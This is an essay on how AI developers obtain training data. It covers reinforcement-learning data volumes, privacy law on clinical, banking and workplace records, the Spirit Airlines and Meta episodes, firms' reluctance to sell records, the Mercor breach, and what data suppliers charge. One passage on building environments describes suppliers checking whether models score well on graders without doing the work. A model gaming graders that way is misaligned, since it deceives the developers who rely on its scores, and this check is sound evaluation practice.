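The published figures vary widely, partly because they count different things. Patel and AJ report that Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 question-answer pairs in one stage of reinforcement learning for Qwen 3. The questions had to be new to the model, spread over many subjects, and as hard as the model could handle, and finding them took a lot of computing. A later stage covered more than 20 domains. Alibaba didn't disclose how many examples it used in that stage, which Patel and AJ take as a sign that the number was much larger.

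The amount of practice also depends on how many times the model attempts each question. At 64 attempts each, 4,000 questions would give 256,000 attempts. People have to write the questions, but the model generates the attempts, so reinforcement learning can need only a little human data if the developer has plenty of computing power.

Dwarkesh Patel's estimate of the human contribution is much higher. In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he writes that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts to produce examples, write rubrics and explain their reasoning. He points to data suppliers' job advertisements for work as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files. The advertisements support his point that the data is specialised, but they can't show how many experts a skill needs.

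### The comparison with people

The millionfold gap mentioned earlier comes from the same essay. Patel assumes that a child hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that comes to about 210 million words, which he treats as roughly 200 million tokens. A model would therefore have to be trained on 200 trillion tokens for the gap to reach a million.

Patel answers three objections. The first is that evolution has already trained us. He replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store the weights of a leading model, which take up terabytes. The second is that children also learn through their senses, which might bring the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would have used only a hundred times more data than a person. Patel thinks sensory data matters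 little, because people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent. The third is that larger models would need less data. He replies that, according to a published formula for how models improve with size, even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less.

He doesn't address the objection most relevant to office work. A commenter called orbital-decay raised it in the Hacker News thread that crescit_eundo (2026) opened on the essay, *The sample efficiency black hole*. Pre-training builds a model from nothing, the commenter argued, so an adult learning something new should be compared with *in-context learning*, in which a trained model picks up a skill from examples or instructions in its prompt. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* had already made much the same argument. A leading model can often adopt a new notation from one example, or use unfamiliar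 software correctly after reading the manual once.

Both sides use the example of learning a new programming language. Patel writes that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn one, but a model does, even after pre-training. Orbital-decay says models learn new languages from the prompt "just fine". They probably mean different levels of skill. A model can write simple programs from a manual, but that doesn't make it an expert, and it will need the manual again next time.

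The researcher Steven Byrnes argued in the comments on the LessWrong essay that prior experience does not explain the whole gap. If it did, self-driving companies could have given an existing algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of general experience and then taught it to drive in 30 hours. Byrnes thinks they would have done this if they could, because it would have been far easier than what they did. The essay's author agreed that some ideas are still missing, but gave a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of an existing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

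The objection is right about the millionfold figure. A developer adding a task to a trained model has already paid for pre-training, and needs to know how much more data that one task will take. But a few examples in the prompt may not be enough. When Lu and colleagues tried this with the valuation task, worked examples raised scores for valuation judgement by 1 point, too little to distinguish from chance, while a table of typical industry assumptions raised them by 4 points.

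## Records of work that contain personal data

A developer who needs examples of a task will probably look first for work that people have already recorded. Hospitals keep clinical notes, banks keep letters to and from customers, and employers can record what their staff do on screen. These records describe identifiable people, so privacy law limits their use even when the organisation holding them has no commercial reason to withhold them.

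### A hospital's clinical notes

Under the Privacy Rule of HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, an American hospital generally can't sell notes about identifiable patients unless each patient authorises the sale. The rule doesn't cover properly *de-identified* notes, so the hospital can license those to a developer. It can de-identify notes by following a checklist or relying on an expert.

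Under the checklist, known as *safe harbor*, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier for patients and their relatives, employers and households. These include names, phone numbers, record numbers, most places smaller than a state, and every part of a date except the year. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining text could identify someone.

Under *expert determination*, a person with suitable statistical training must conclude that the risk of an expected recipient identifying a patient is very small, and must document the reasons. The expert can let the hospital keep details that the checklist would remove, such as exact dates. Exact dates can matter a great deal for training, because the year alone may not show whether a fever began two days before a new drug was started or two days after.

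Both methods are easier to apply to a table, where birthdays have their own column, than to free text, such as a nurse's note that the patient's daughter, who is the mayor, called again. Software has to find identifying details like these, and it will miss some. If a million notes contain ten identifiers each and the software catches 99 per cent of them, 100,000 remain.

Hospitals can share de-identified patient records on a useful scale. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston has contributed more than 300,000 de-identified discharge summaries to MIMIC, a research database. Its users must complete training and agree to use the notes only for scientific research, so a company building a product would need a different licence.

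### A bank's letters to and from its customers

A European bank has to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers all personal data. It needs a *lawful basis*, such as the customer's consent, for each use of the data. Under the rule of *purpose limitation*, it also can't reuse data in a way that is incompatible with its original purpose for collecting it. A customer who writes to dispute a charge expects the bank to use her letter to settle the dispute, and training a model is a different purpose. To decide whether the two purposes are compatible, the bank has to consider how closely they are linked, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the customer and what safeguards it has. It would have a better case for a model that helps its own staff answer disputes than for one that a developer sells to every bank in Europe.

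Asking every past customer for consent would be slow, and many would never reply, so a developer is more likely to rely on another lawful basis, *legitimate interest*. The European Data Protection Board, which works to keep national privacy regulators consistent, explained in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) how they should assess this basis for AI models. The developer's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, not speculative. The personal data must be necessary for that interest, meaning no less intrusive method would work. Finally, the interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh the developer's interest. Regulators should consider what those people could reasonably expect, and few who complained about a bank charge in 2015 expected a language model to learn from their letter.

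The necessity test could become harder to pass as alternatives improve. A developer that can train an equally good model on invented letters will struggle to justify using real ones.

Some letters also contain sensitive data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. For example, a customer might explain missed payments by describing her cancer treatment. The EDPB cites a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on data that is collected in bulk and can't be separated at the time of collection. Under that ruling, if even one item is sensitive and no exception applies, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set. A developer who copied a bank's entire archive could therefore be barred from using any of it because of a few letters. The bank would do better to remove those letters before handing anything over.

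A breach can also affect the developer's customers. If a model still contains personal data, the EDPB expects any other company that deploys it to make an appropriate check that the developer did not train it unlawfully. If the developer can show that the model is anonymous and that using it involves no personal data, the earlier breach should not affect later use. Developers thus have a strong reason to prove anonymity, but the standard is demanding, as the discussion of memorisation below explains.

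European law has since moved somewhat in developers' favour. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data with codes in place of names is not always personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. The bank holds the key to the codes, so it must still tell customers who will receive their data. Two months later the European Commission proposed an amendment to the GDPR that would confirm legitimate interest as a possible legal basis for AI development and allow some leftover sensitive data to remain in training sets.

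An American bank has more freedom. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, it generally has to notify customers and let them opt out before it shares their financial details with an unrelated company. These limits don't apply to data that doesn't identify anyone.

### Recordings of employees' screens

In 2026 Meta began recording how its American staff used their computers. Its Model Capability Initiative captured clicks, keystrokes, menu choices and occasional screenshots in work applications, according to Fox News' *Meta tracks workers to train AI agents*. A Meta spokesman told Reuters that models needed real examples of how people use computers (Paul and Horwitz, 2026). He said Meta would not use the recordings to judge anyone's performance.

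American law was not the main obstacle, since companies there generally have broad authority to monitor staff if they give notice, as Fox News also reported. In *The Boss Is Watching. Now The Law Is Watching The Boss* (2026), the law firm Dickinson Wright found little federal regulation of the practice but described a package of laws that California adopted on 30 September 2026 as the first comprehensive state rules on AI-powered monitoring. The notice that companies give workers can also leave out a lot. Bussewitz (2026) reported in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* that researchers at three American universities found common monitoring programs had passed workers' names and email addresses to hundreds of outside companies without clearly disclosing it.

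The rules are much stricter in parts of Europe. German courts allow employers to log keystrokes only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspicion of a serious crime, and Italy forbids electronic monitoring of productivity, according to Artvoice's *Meta Is Recording Its Employees’ Keystrokes And Mouse Clicks To Train AI*, which draws on Reuters' reporting. Asking employees for consent may not help, because European regulators doubt that they can freely refuse their employer.

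Meta suspended its programme because employees objected to it and the data was poorly secured. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against it, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They feared that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some thought the data would help replace them. Meta at first offered no way to opt out. In June it let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes during sensitive work, which the protesters considered inadequate. An engineer then discovered that people across the company could open the collected data, including private conversations, and Meta switched the programme off within hours. It was still suspended in September, and Meta said participation would be optional if it returned.

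It is unclear from this episode how useful the recordings were. In July, a manager said that Meta had not trained its latest models on them, but Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, reportedly told staff that month that the data had been more useful than expected (NDTV, *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*). Both statements could be true if Meta had only run experiments with the data.

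An employee's permission also covers only the employee. If a hospital clerk agrees to a recording, the video still shows patients, so the hospital has to treat it as carefully as the notes. A developer can avoid this by paying people to do the same work with invented patients, though making new recordings takes time.

### Why removing names is not enough

The first very large sale of workplace messages for AI training shows how hard it is to hide the people in them. Spirit Airlines, an American carrier, stopped flying in May 2026, and Google agreed to pay $10 million for its internal files. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a bankruptcy judge approved the sale on 17 November, and estimates the collection at 100 million emails and half a billion Microsoft Teams chat messages. Other estimates are far higher. Infobae's *Google comprará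 datos de una aerolínea en liquidación para entrenar IA* (2026) gives 1.9 billion emails from 91,000 accounts, relying on another outlet's summary of the court file.

The flight attendants' union had objected that the sale agreement kept the connections between different sets of records. According to My Big Plunge's *Google Is Buying Spirit Airlines’ Data for $10 Million to Train AI*, the union feared that someone could use these connections to reconstruct information about individuals or small groups. Suppose a code replaces a flight attendant's name in every message. If one message mentions her jury service in March and another her move to Detroit in June, a former colleague may recognize her. The developer could break the link between the messages by giving her a new code in each one, but a model could then no longer follow her work from the first complaint to the final refund.

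Google accepted further limits before the union withdrew its objection. A separate company, Tonic AI, must remove anything that could identify a person, and an independent assessor must check the result. Google may not try to re-identify anyone. These protections are substantial but depend partly on Google keeping its promise and keeping the data secure. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs a privacy company, told Smalley that someone always finds a way to connect the details once such data is copied, licensed or stolen.

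The sale also excludes medical histories, drug and alcohol tests, disciplinary files, payroll, union grievances and other records. Infobae reports that Google can withdraw if the cleaning removes more than 8 per cent of the data. That limit applies only to the amount removed, but the exclusions also affect which tasks the data covers. Payroll files might be less than 1 per cent of an airline's archive, yet removing them could leave a model with almost no examples of how to run a payroll. Meta's 30-minute pause would have left similar gaps, since staff would have used it most during sensitive tasks.

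A trained model can itself reveal personal data, because it may learn to predict a passage by memorising it. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), one of the studies the EDPB cites, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word from OpenAI's GPT-2. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some had appeared in only one training document. Developers can reduce memorisation by deleting duplicate documents, and they can block some outputs that match the training data, but neither measure guarantees against leaks.

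The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) does not treat every trained model as anonymous, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights even if the developer never meant the model to produce it. To call a model anonymous, the developer must show that people are very unlikely to obtain such data from it, deliberately or by accident, using any means they could reasonably be expected to try. An attacker may also learn something personal without extracting any text. For example, if he can tell that a model was trained on a particular person's record, and all the records came from a cancer clinic, he has learned something about that person's health.

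### What technical protections can do

*Differential privacy* limits how much any single record can influence the trained model. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two collections D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible trained models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here P is a probability, and δ is a very small allowance for cases where the main limit fails. A smaller ε gives more protection. If ε is 0.1, adding someone's record can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely, apart from δ. The factor is about 7.4 if ε is 2 and nearly 3,000 if ε is 8, so the guarantee at 8 is very weak.

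The developer limits how much each record can change the weights and adds random noise to the combined change. The protection depends on what counts as a record. If a customer wrote 40 letters and each one counts separately with an ε of 0.1, her combined protection may be as weak as an ε of 4, which would let her letters change the probability of a given outcome by a factor of about 55. The developer can treat all her letters as one record instead, but that usually requires more noise or more customers.

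The noise reduces accuracy. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a small language model that it had trained from scratch with an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google found no detectable memorisation in its tests, but judged the model roughly as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Accuracy should fall less when a developer adds private data to a model that has already learned language from public text. The method still works best for patterns that many people's records share. A model can learn a bank's usual reply to a disputed charge, but is unlikely to learn from a strange case that occurred once, and such cases are part of the reason DePue wants private data.

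With *federated learning*, the records stay where they are. The developer sends a model to each hospital, which trains it on its own notes and returns only the changes to the weights. The developer then averages these changes. This reduces the risk of someone stealing one huge collection, but the changes can reveal some of the text, and the model can still memorise it. Each hospital also needs powerful computers and staff to run them. Because the developer can't read the notes, it is hard to throw out bad examples or to see why a grader is wrong.

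*Confidential computing* keeps data encrypted in memory while special processors work on it. The data's owner can check which program is running before releasing the decryption key. This protects records from the cloud company's staff and, if the program is set up properly, from the developer's. It doesn't affect accuracy, but it takes engineering effort and slows some calculations. The model can still memorise records, because it learns the same things from them as it would on an ordinary computer.

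*Synthetic substitutes* are invented records that imitate real ones. A developer can train one model on real clinical notes, have it write fictional notes, and use only the fictional notes to train the product. But the first model may copy real passages, so the developer has to check its output or train it with differential privacy. Forethought points out that, with current methods, purely synthetic data often works less well than a mixture that includes some human data. The fictional notes will also omit any pattern the first model failed to learn.

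For many office tasks, a better use of synthetic data may be to build a training environment. Staff who already have lawful access to a bank's letters could identify the common kinds of dispute, then create fictional customers with similar disputes. The model would practise on these cases without seeing a real letter. This would remove much of the privacy problem, but people would have to design the cases and write the graders.

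### Which records a developer can use

Whether a developer can use an archive depends on what they take from it and where. The table sorts the three kinds of record on privacy grounds alone.

| Records | Usable now | Usable at a price | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | American notes that a hospital has already de-identified, within the terms of their licence | An American archive that still needs de-identification and an expert's approval | Sale of identifiable American notes without patients' authorisation |
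| Bank correspondence | Templates and procedures that mention no customers | European letters without sensitive details, if the bank can justify the new purpose | European archives containing inseparable sensitive data, where no exception applies |
| Screen recordings | Volunteers working with invented customers | American staff doing real work, after removal of customers' data | Routine keystroke logging of staff in Germany |

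The middle column probably contains most of the records a developer would want, but not everyone thinks paying for them is enough. Brokers already buy companies' emails and chat messages for AI training, sometimes without the staff knowing. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, called it an "ethically gray area" whether employees' consent covers such a sale, according to IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI*.

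Forethought doubts that legal barriers to customer data will delay automation much, but it assumes the far more efficient learning methods mentioned earlier, with which a few hundred volunteers might provide enough examples for a job. Present methods may need far more examples than volunteers can provide, and privacy law makes it expensive to use the large archives that could supply them.

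## Records of work that firms keep secret

A firm may be legally free to share its records and still refuse. A customs broker, for example, gets importers' goods through customs. Its files show which product descriptions inspectors accept and how its staff got difficult shipments released, and much of what clients pay for is in those files. If an AI company trained a model on them and sold it to everyone, a rival broker could subscribe and offer the same service, and some importers might stop using brokers altogether. For this reason, Forethought considers refusal the strong default today.

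### What the contracts allow

Businesses already send AI companies many records when they use a model at work, but standard contracts prevent the AI companies from training on them. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar it from training models on what customers submit or on the answers they receive. Both count as the customer's confidential information, which Anthropic must destroy on request, apart from backups and copies that the law requires it to keep. By default, OpenAI also does not train on data from its API or from the versions of ChatGPT it sells to businesses, schools and hospitals, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*.

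Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a customer can switch on a "Development Partner Mode" that lets Anthropic train on whatever the customer submits. The terms also let Anthropic offer a tuning service, which uses a customer's data to adapt a model for that customer's use only.

*Zero data retention* goes further than a ban on training, because a developer that keeps no copy of the data can't train on it later, even if its policy changes. OpenAI promises eligible customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it will not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request, except for images flagged as possible child abuse, which it must report by law.

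Safety monitoring makes this promise harder to keep, because some misuse only becomes visible across many requests. In August 2026 OpenAI was testing automated checks that would report the type and severity of a problem to its staff without showing them the text. Under Anthropic's terms, by contrast, the company may keep copies of inputs and outputs for safety reviews of models it designates as "Covered Models", even if the customer has a zero-retention agreement. This doesn't give it permission to train on them.

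Developers therefore can't count on ordinary business use to fill the gaps in their data. A commenter on DePue's post predicted that most large enterprises with valuable data would insist on zero retention, and that many would switch suppliers if they suspected a developer of trying to get around it.

### Selling the records

Forethought gives two replies to the argument for refusal. The first is that a developer could pay a broker more for its files than all the profit the broker expects to make, perhaps in the developer's own shares, and still profit. A model trained on those files could create far more value across the economy than the broker could ever earn from them. This reply concerns a time when AI systems have already automated AI research. Forethought says the gains to be shared are much smaller today, so it isn't surprised that firms don't sell.

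The developer doesn't have to share the gains generously, however large they are. Suppose an industry has four customs brokers, each worth $100 million, and their files largely overlap. Once one broker sells its files, the developer offers a model to everyone and all four brokers lose business. Each further set of files improves the model by less than the one before.

| Brokers that have sold | Value of each broker's remaining business | What the next broker loses by selling |
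|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $30 million |
| 1 | $70 million | $25 million |
| 2 | $45 million | $20 million |
| 3 | $25 million | $15 million |
| 4 | $10 million | – |

If the developer offers each broker $35 million, the first to accept has a business worth $70 million plus the payment, or $105 million in total, a gain of $5 million as long as the others refuse. But the others are now worth only $70 million each, and a second broker that sells will have $45 million + $35 million = $80 million. The third and fourth gain by selling for the same reason. Once all of them have sold, each has $10 million + $35 million = $45 million, less than half of what it started with, even though selling was always better for a broker than refusing.

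Each sale also lowers the minimum price the next broker will accept. The first needs at least $30 million to make up for its immediate loss, but the last needs only $15 million because it has already lost most of its advantage. A developer that bargained with them one at a time could get all four sets of files for little more than $90 million, even though the brokers would lose $360 million worth of business. Forethought's reply shows that a developer might be able to afford the full $360 million, but the developer may not have to pay that much.

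A broker should set its price by what it expects the others to do. It should ask for $90 million if its own sale would lead all the others to sell, but accept anything above $15 million if they would sell anyway. The brokers would do best if they all refused to sell, but agreeing to do so might break competition law.

Holding out works better when the developer needs every firm's records. Forethought gives the example of three companies that supply the bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches and each make $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, and the third company can take $4 of that because it controls the one ingredient still missing. The two sellers are left with $1 between them, half of what they made before. An equal split of the $9 would give each company $3, less than the $4 it could get as the only one holding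 out, so each would rather be the one that holds out.

Forethought isn't sure how realistic this is. It probably applies better to firms at different stages of the same work than to direct competitors. Four brokers will mostly have seen the same kinds of shipment, so a developer can manage without one of them. But a broker, a shipping line and a port each know a different part of what happened to a shipment, so the last of them to agree could demand a lot in return.

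A sale can also fail because the two sides disagree about what the data is worth, or because the chief executive wants to go on running the company. Some firms will wait because they expect prices to rise, which is reasonable if DePue is right that data becomes more valuable as models improve. The commenter on his post claimed that many publishers who let OpenAI train on their work in 2023 and 2024 now regret it for this reason. Waiting is risky for the four brokers because a rival may sell first.

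### A model for one firm

Forethought finds its second reply more convincing. In it, the developer signs an exclusive agreement with one firm and tunes a model on that firm's records for its use alone. A broker with such an agreement keeps its advantage over rivals and avoids the losses in the table. It also has less reason to hold out, because it is buying a service that will save it money rather than giving up a secret.

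The broker has to trust the developer. Suppose it pays Anthropic $200,000 a year under the standard terms, and Anthropic breaks them by training a general model on the broker's files. In the example above, this could cost the broker $30 million. But the terms exclude claims for lost profits and limit damages to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, so the broker could recover at most $200,000. It could also ask a court to order Anthropic to stop, but that would help little once the broker's rivals had the model. Anthropic can change the terms on 30 days' notice, but not retroactively. A big customer could presumably negotiate a larger penalty.

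A penalty deters a developer only if the customer can detect the breach and prove it. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an article from the law firm Beck Reed Riden, treats proof of use as one of the hardest questions in such cases. Forethought points out that the tuning can happen inside the customer's own computing environment, so the data never leaves the customer's control. This would remove much of the need for trust if the finished model stays there too.

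An exclusive agreement protects the firm's owners, but not employees who fear that the model will replace them. At Meta, staff objected to recordings that were meant for their own employer's models. Employees' cooperation matters more here than in a sale of old files, because tuning a model well requires somebody to explain why the broker handled a shipment as it did and to judge the model's attempts. Staff who expect to lose their jobs have little reason to do this carefully. The firm could offer them bonuses or guarantee their jobs, but either would reduce what it saves.

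The exclusive model also learns from fewer examples. If each of the four brokers has 5,000 difficult shipments on file and a certain kind of dispute comes up in one of every 2,500, each broker has about two examples and the four together have about eight. Forethought accepts that learning would be slower without pooling, but here too it assumes learning methods far more efficient than today's. With present methods, two examples are unlikely to be enough.

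The developer would also have to repeat much of the tuning and grading for every firm, and each firm's fees would have to cover that work. A bank with 50,000 employees might find this worth paying for, but a broker with 30 probably wouldn't. The developer also can't use one broker's records to help the next.

Competition may still push firms towards such agreements. Forethought argues that once one company in a competitive industry has adopted AI, the others will find it very hard to avoid doing the same. If an exclusive model let one broker cut its prices, the other three would need something similar. But they could get it without giving up their secrets, so this pressure does more to spread exclusive models than to make archives available for general training.

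### Ways round a refusal

A developer can get some of the same knowledge by partnering with the companies that make a firm's software. Barber and Denain describe a wave of such partnerships, including Anthropic's with Benchling, which makes software for biology laboratories, and OpenAI's with Shopify and Stripe for shopping. Barber and Denain don't know the exact terms, but they think the software companies often help to build practice environments, since these companies know their own products' unusual cases better than anyone. A software company can show a developer how its program handles a customs form, but it may not be free to pass on the forms that brokers filled in, and its program won't contain the phone call that got the goods released.

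Some companies don't want AI agents using their products. Amazon has blocked most agents from its site and sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over its shopping agent.

DePue suggests that AI companies use their high valuations to buy datasets or entire companies, and mentions running companies at a loss for their data. Buying one of the four brokers would cost at least $100 million. The broker would still be worth $70 million after the developer released the model, so the net cost would be about the same as buying the files. The developer would also get records of all the broker's future work and staff who could explain the files. Any confidentiality promises the broker had made to clients would normally still apply.

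Records are easier to buy from firms that have shut down, because those firms no longer have competitors to fear. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives*, which summarises a Forbes report, says that SimpleClosure, which helps start-ups wind down, processed nearly 100 sales of source code, emails, chat messages and other records in a year. The sellers received between $10,000 and $100,000 each. Even at the top price, 100 such sales would total $10 million, the amount Google agreed to pay for Spirit Airlines' files alone.

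These archives come from an unrepresentative group of firms. Start-ups are young, and the ones that close may not have done the work well. But a failing firm in an established industry could matter a lot. If one of the four brokers were about to close and its business were worth only $5 million, it could lose no more than that by selling its records, so it would accept far less than $30 million for them. The sale would hurt the other three brokers just as much.

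### Files from contractors' earlier jobs

People keep their skills when they leave a firm, and AI companies already hire them for those skills. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data, places tens of thousands of them in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A former customs broker can usually invent a shipment and show how she would clear it, which is legally much safer than handing over her old employer's files.

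OpenAI and Handshake AI, another supplier, have nevertheless asked contractors for real documents, spreadsheets, presentations and code from past or current jobs, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which relies on a report in Wired. Wired had seen an internal document that told contractors to choose work that had taken hours or days. Contractors were to pair each file with the request that led to it, such as a manager's instruction. Archives of finished work often lack these requests, which are most of what a developer needs to turn a file into a task. The quoted instructions refer to measuring how well models perform, while the report describes both training and evaluation.

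OpenAI told contractors to remove personal and confidential information first, and pointed them to a ChatGPT-based tool for this. Lawyers cited in the report warned that each contractor is left to judge what is confidential, and that scrubbing can miss details embedded in code or structured data.

Mercor has offered to pay people for their past work, according to Gizmodo's *AI Training Data Giant Mercor Is Reportedly Looking to Buy the Work*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Visual effects artists said the company had asked for production scenes with camera and motion data. Mercor told the Journal that it "does not buy intellectual property", but the Journal reported that some of Mercor's messages included the words "looking to purchase".

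The main legal difficulty is that employers generally own what their staff produce at work. A contractor may have no right to sell an old presentation even if nothing in it is secret. She may also have signed a confidentiality agreement covering much more than the firm's most valuable information. Trade-secret law adds a further risk. In the United States, it covers, roughly, information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret.

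Removing names doesn't solve these problems. A broker's spreadsheet of product descriptions that inspectors accept would still belong to the broker without its clients' names, and still be the file a rival most wanted. If the contractor removed everything confidential, there might be little left to learn from.

The employer may still find it hard to win in court. A judge dismissed claims by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over trade secrets that former employees had allegedly taken to OpenAI. According to Beck Reed Riden, xAI had not stated facts suggesting that OpenAI encouraged the theft, and had not alleged that OpenAI received or used the material. A developer that asks contractors to upload old work would find it harder to deny involvement, though an instruction to remove confidential material would help its defence. The employer would also have to find out that its file had been uploaded.

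### The Mercor breach

In spring 2026 hackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free software library that many companies use to connect their applications to AI models. The altered versions were available for only about 40 minutes. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data and published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor had not confirmed the full extent of the theft, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*.

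In April, The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Meta had stopped its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI was investigating but had kept its projects going. Anthropic had made no public comment. Mercor worked for several competing developers at once, so a single theft may have exposed how each of them selected and labelled its data. AI companies protect this information much as a broker protects its files. Barber and Denain found that developers were building more environments themselves partly to keep their training priorities confidential.

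Contractors also sued. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, counts at least seven class actions by late April. One suit alleges that Mercor monitored contractors' computers, shared the data with clients and trained clients' models on material that other companies may own, according to Law in Action. If the allegations are true, Mercor could have obtained some of a firm's records through a former employee's laptop, even if the firm had refused every offer for them.

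The breach does not seem to have ruined Mercor. The Next Web put its annualised revenue at $500 million in September 2025, and 20VC's *Mercor CEO on Why Application Layer Companies Have No Defensibility* (2026), a podcast page from 1 June, gives $1.5 billion. Those figures don't separate the months before and after the breach, but they make a mass departure of customers unlikely. AI developers depend on such suppliers to find experts quickly, so they have a strong reason to keep using them after a breach. A customs broker that had lent its files to Mercor would have much less reason to do so again.

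## Paying people to create the data

A developer who can't get a firm's records can pay people who know the work to make new examples. These experts can invent the clients, which avoids most of the privacy problem, and can rely on their own skill instead of a former employer's files. But somebody has to produce each example.

OpenAI has paid former investment bankers to create training data. El Chmouri (2025), in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload*, reported for Bloomberg that more than 100 of them were working on an effort code-named Project Mercury. They came from firms such as JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs and earned $150 an hour. They wrote instructions and built the kinds of financial model that junior bankers build for restructurings, stock market listings and other deals.

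### From recruitment to delivery

Applicants to Project Mercury had almost no contact with people. A chatbot interviewed them for about 20 minutes about their CVs, and they then took a test on financial statements and another on building a model. OpenAI told Bloomberg that outside suppliers recruit, manage and pay its experts. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) names Mercor, Surge and Handshake among these suppliers and says that contracts usually last at least three months.

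Each contractor had to submit about one financial model a week, so 100 of them would produce roughly 5,000 in a year. The contractor wrote an instruction in simple terms and then carried it out in Excel, following the industry's formatting conventions, including those for margins and italicized percentages. A reviewer sent back comments, and the contractor fixed any problems before the work went into OpenAI's systems.

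Training by imitation requires only an instruction and a finished workbook, but for reinforcement learning the supplier also needs an environment and a grader. According to Kourabi and Patel, software engineers build the environment, while experts describe the workflow, write the expected solution and specify what the grader should reward. Suppliers often hire developers overseas to copy websites. More elaborate environments combine copies of several products, so that a simulated colleague can message the model on Slack halfway through a job and ask for something different.

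If no program can check the result, an expert has to write a rubric. The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025) reports that people often spend ten hours or more refining one rubric, which may have over a dozen criteria. AI developers order tens or hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run, according to people in the industry. At ten hours each, 100,000 rubrics would take a million hours, which is about a year of full-time work for 500 people.

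The next step is a *blind solve*, in which a second expert attempts the task with only the instructions and files that the model will get. Her success shows that the task is possible, while a failure may mean that the task's author left out a fact he had in mind. If she reaches a different answer that she can defend, the grader should probably accept both answers. One founder told Barber and Denain that tasks the model always fails need this check. Bloomberg's account of Project Mercury mentions a reviewer but no blind solve.

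The supplier then needs to check whether models can cheat. It can run current models on the task many times, read the high-scoring attempts, and fix the grader if a model scored well without doing the work. It can also use these attempts to check whether the pass rate is in a useful range.

Suppliers often deliver the finished environment as a *container*, a software package that runs the same way on different computers. The developer can use it for reinforcement learning, for testing, or for collecting successful attempts for another model to imitate. Anthropic buys from more than a dozen environment companies, and Kourabi and Patel believe it requires these companies to follow its technical standards in most fields so that it can manage them all.

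Besiroglu and colleagues doubt that part-time experts can create good data for long projects, because people who work sporadically never build up enough context. A banker who submits one workbook a week can capture a valuation, but she would find it much harder to recreate a six-month merger in which the buyer changes its mind and the lawyers find a problem in the accounts. Besiroglu and colleagues would instead have full-time specialists spend months building such an environment.

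### What suppliers charge

Most contracts are private, so the best published prices come from interviews Barber and Denain conducted around the start of 2026 and from Kourabi and Patel's January 2026 report.

| Item | Usual price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000; $20,000 is possible but rare | Barber and Denain |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
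| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price | Barber and Denain |

A few tasks cost $20,000, and these involve especially complex software engineering. A researcher at one of the newer AI companies had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000. At the usual price of $200 to $2,000 per task, a $400,000 contract would buy between 200 and 2,000 tasks.

Many tasks can share one software copy, which lowers the cost per task. A $20,000 copy of a website adds $100 to the cost of each task if it supports 200 tasks, and a $300,000 copy of Slack adds $1,000 if it supports 300. Developers can also reuse the copies to train later models. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of copied websites, which would cost several million dollars at $20,000 each.

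*Feeding the machine* reports that only a few developers buy most of the data, which would explain the price of exclusivity. A supplier that sells a task exclusively to one of five big customers gives up the chance to sell it to the other four.

### Adding up the cost of one task

Published pay rates make it possible to estimate where the money goes. Project Mercury paid $150 an hour. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes a lower-paying platform that advertises $50 an hour to mathematicians but pays $25 for reviewing other people's questions, which makes up half the tasks it assigns.

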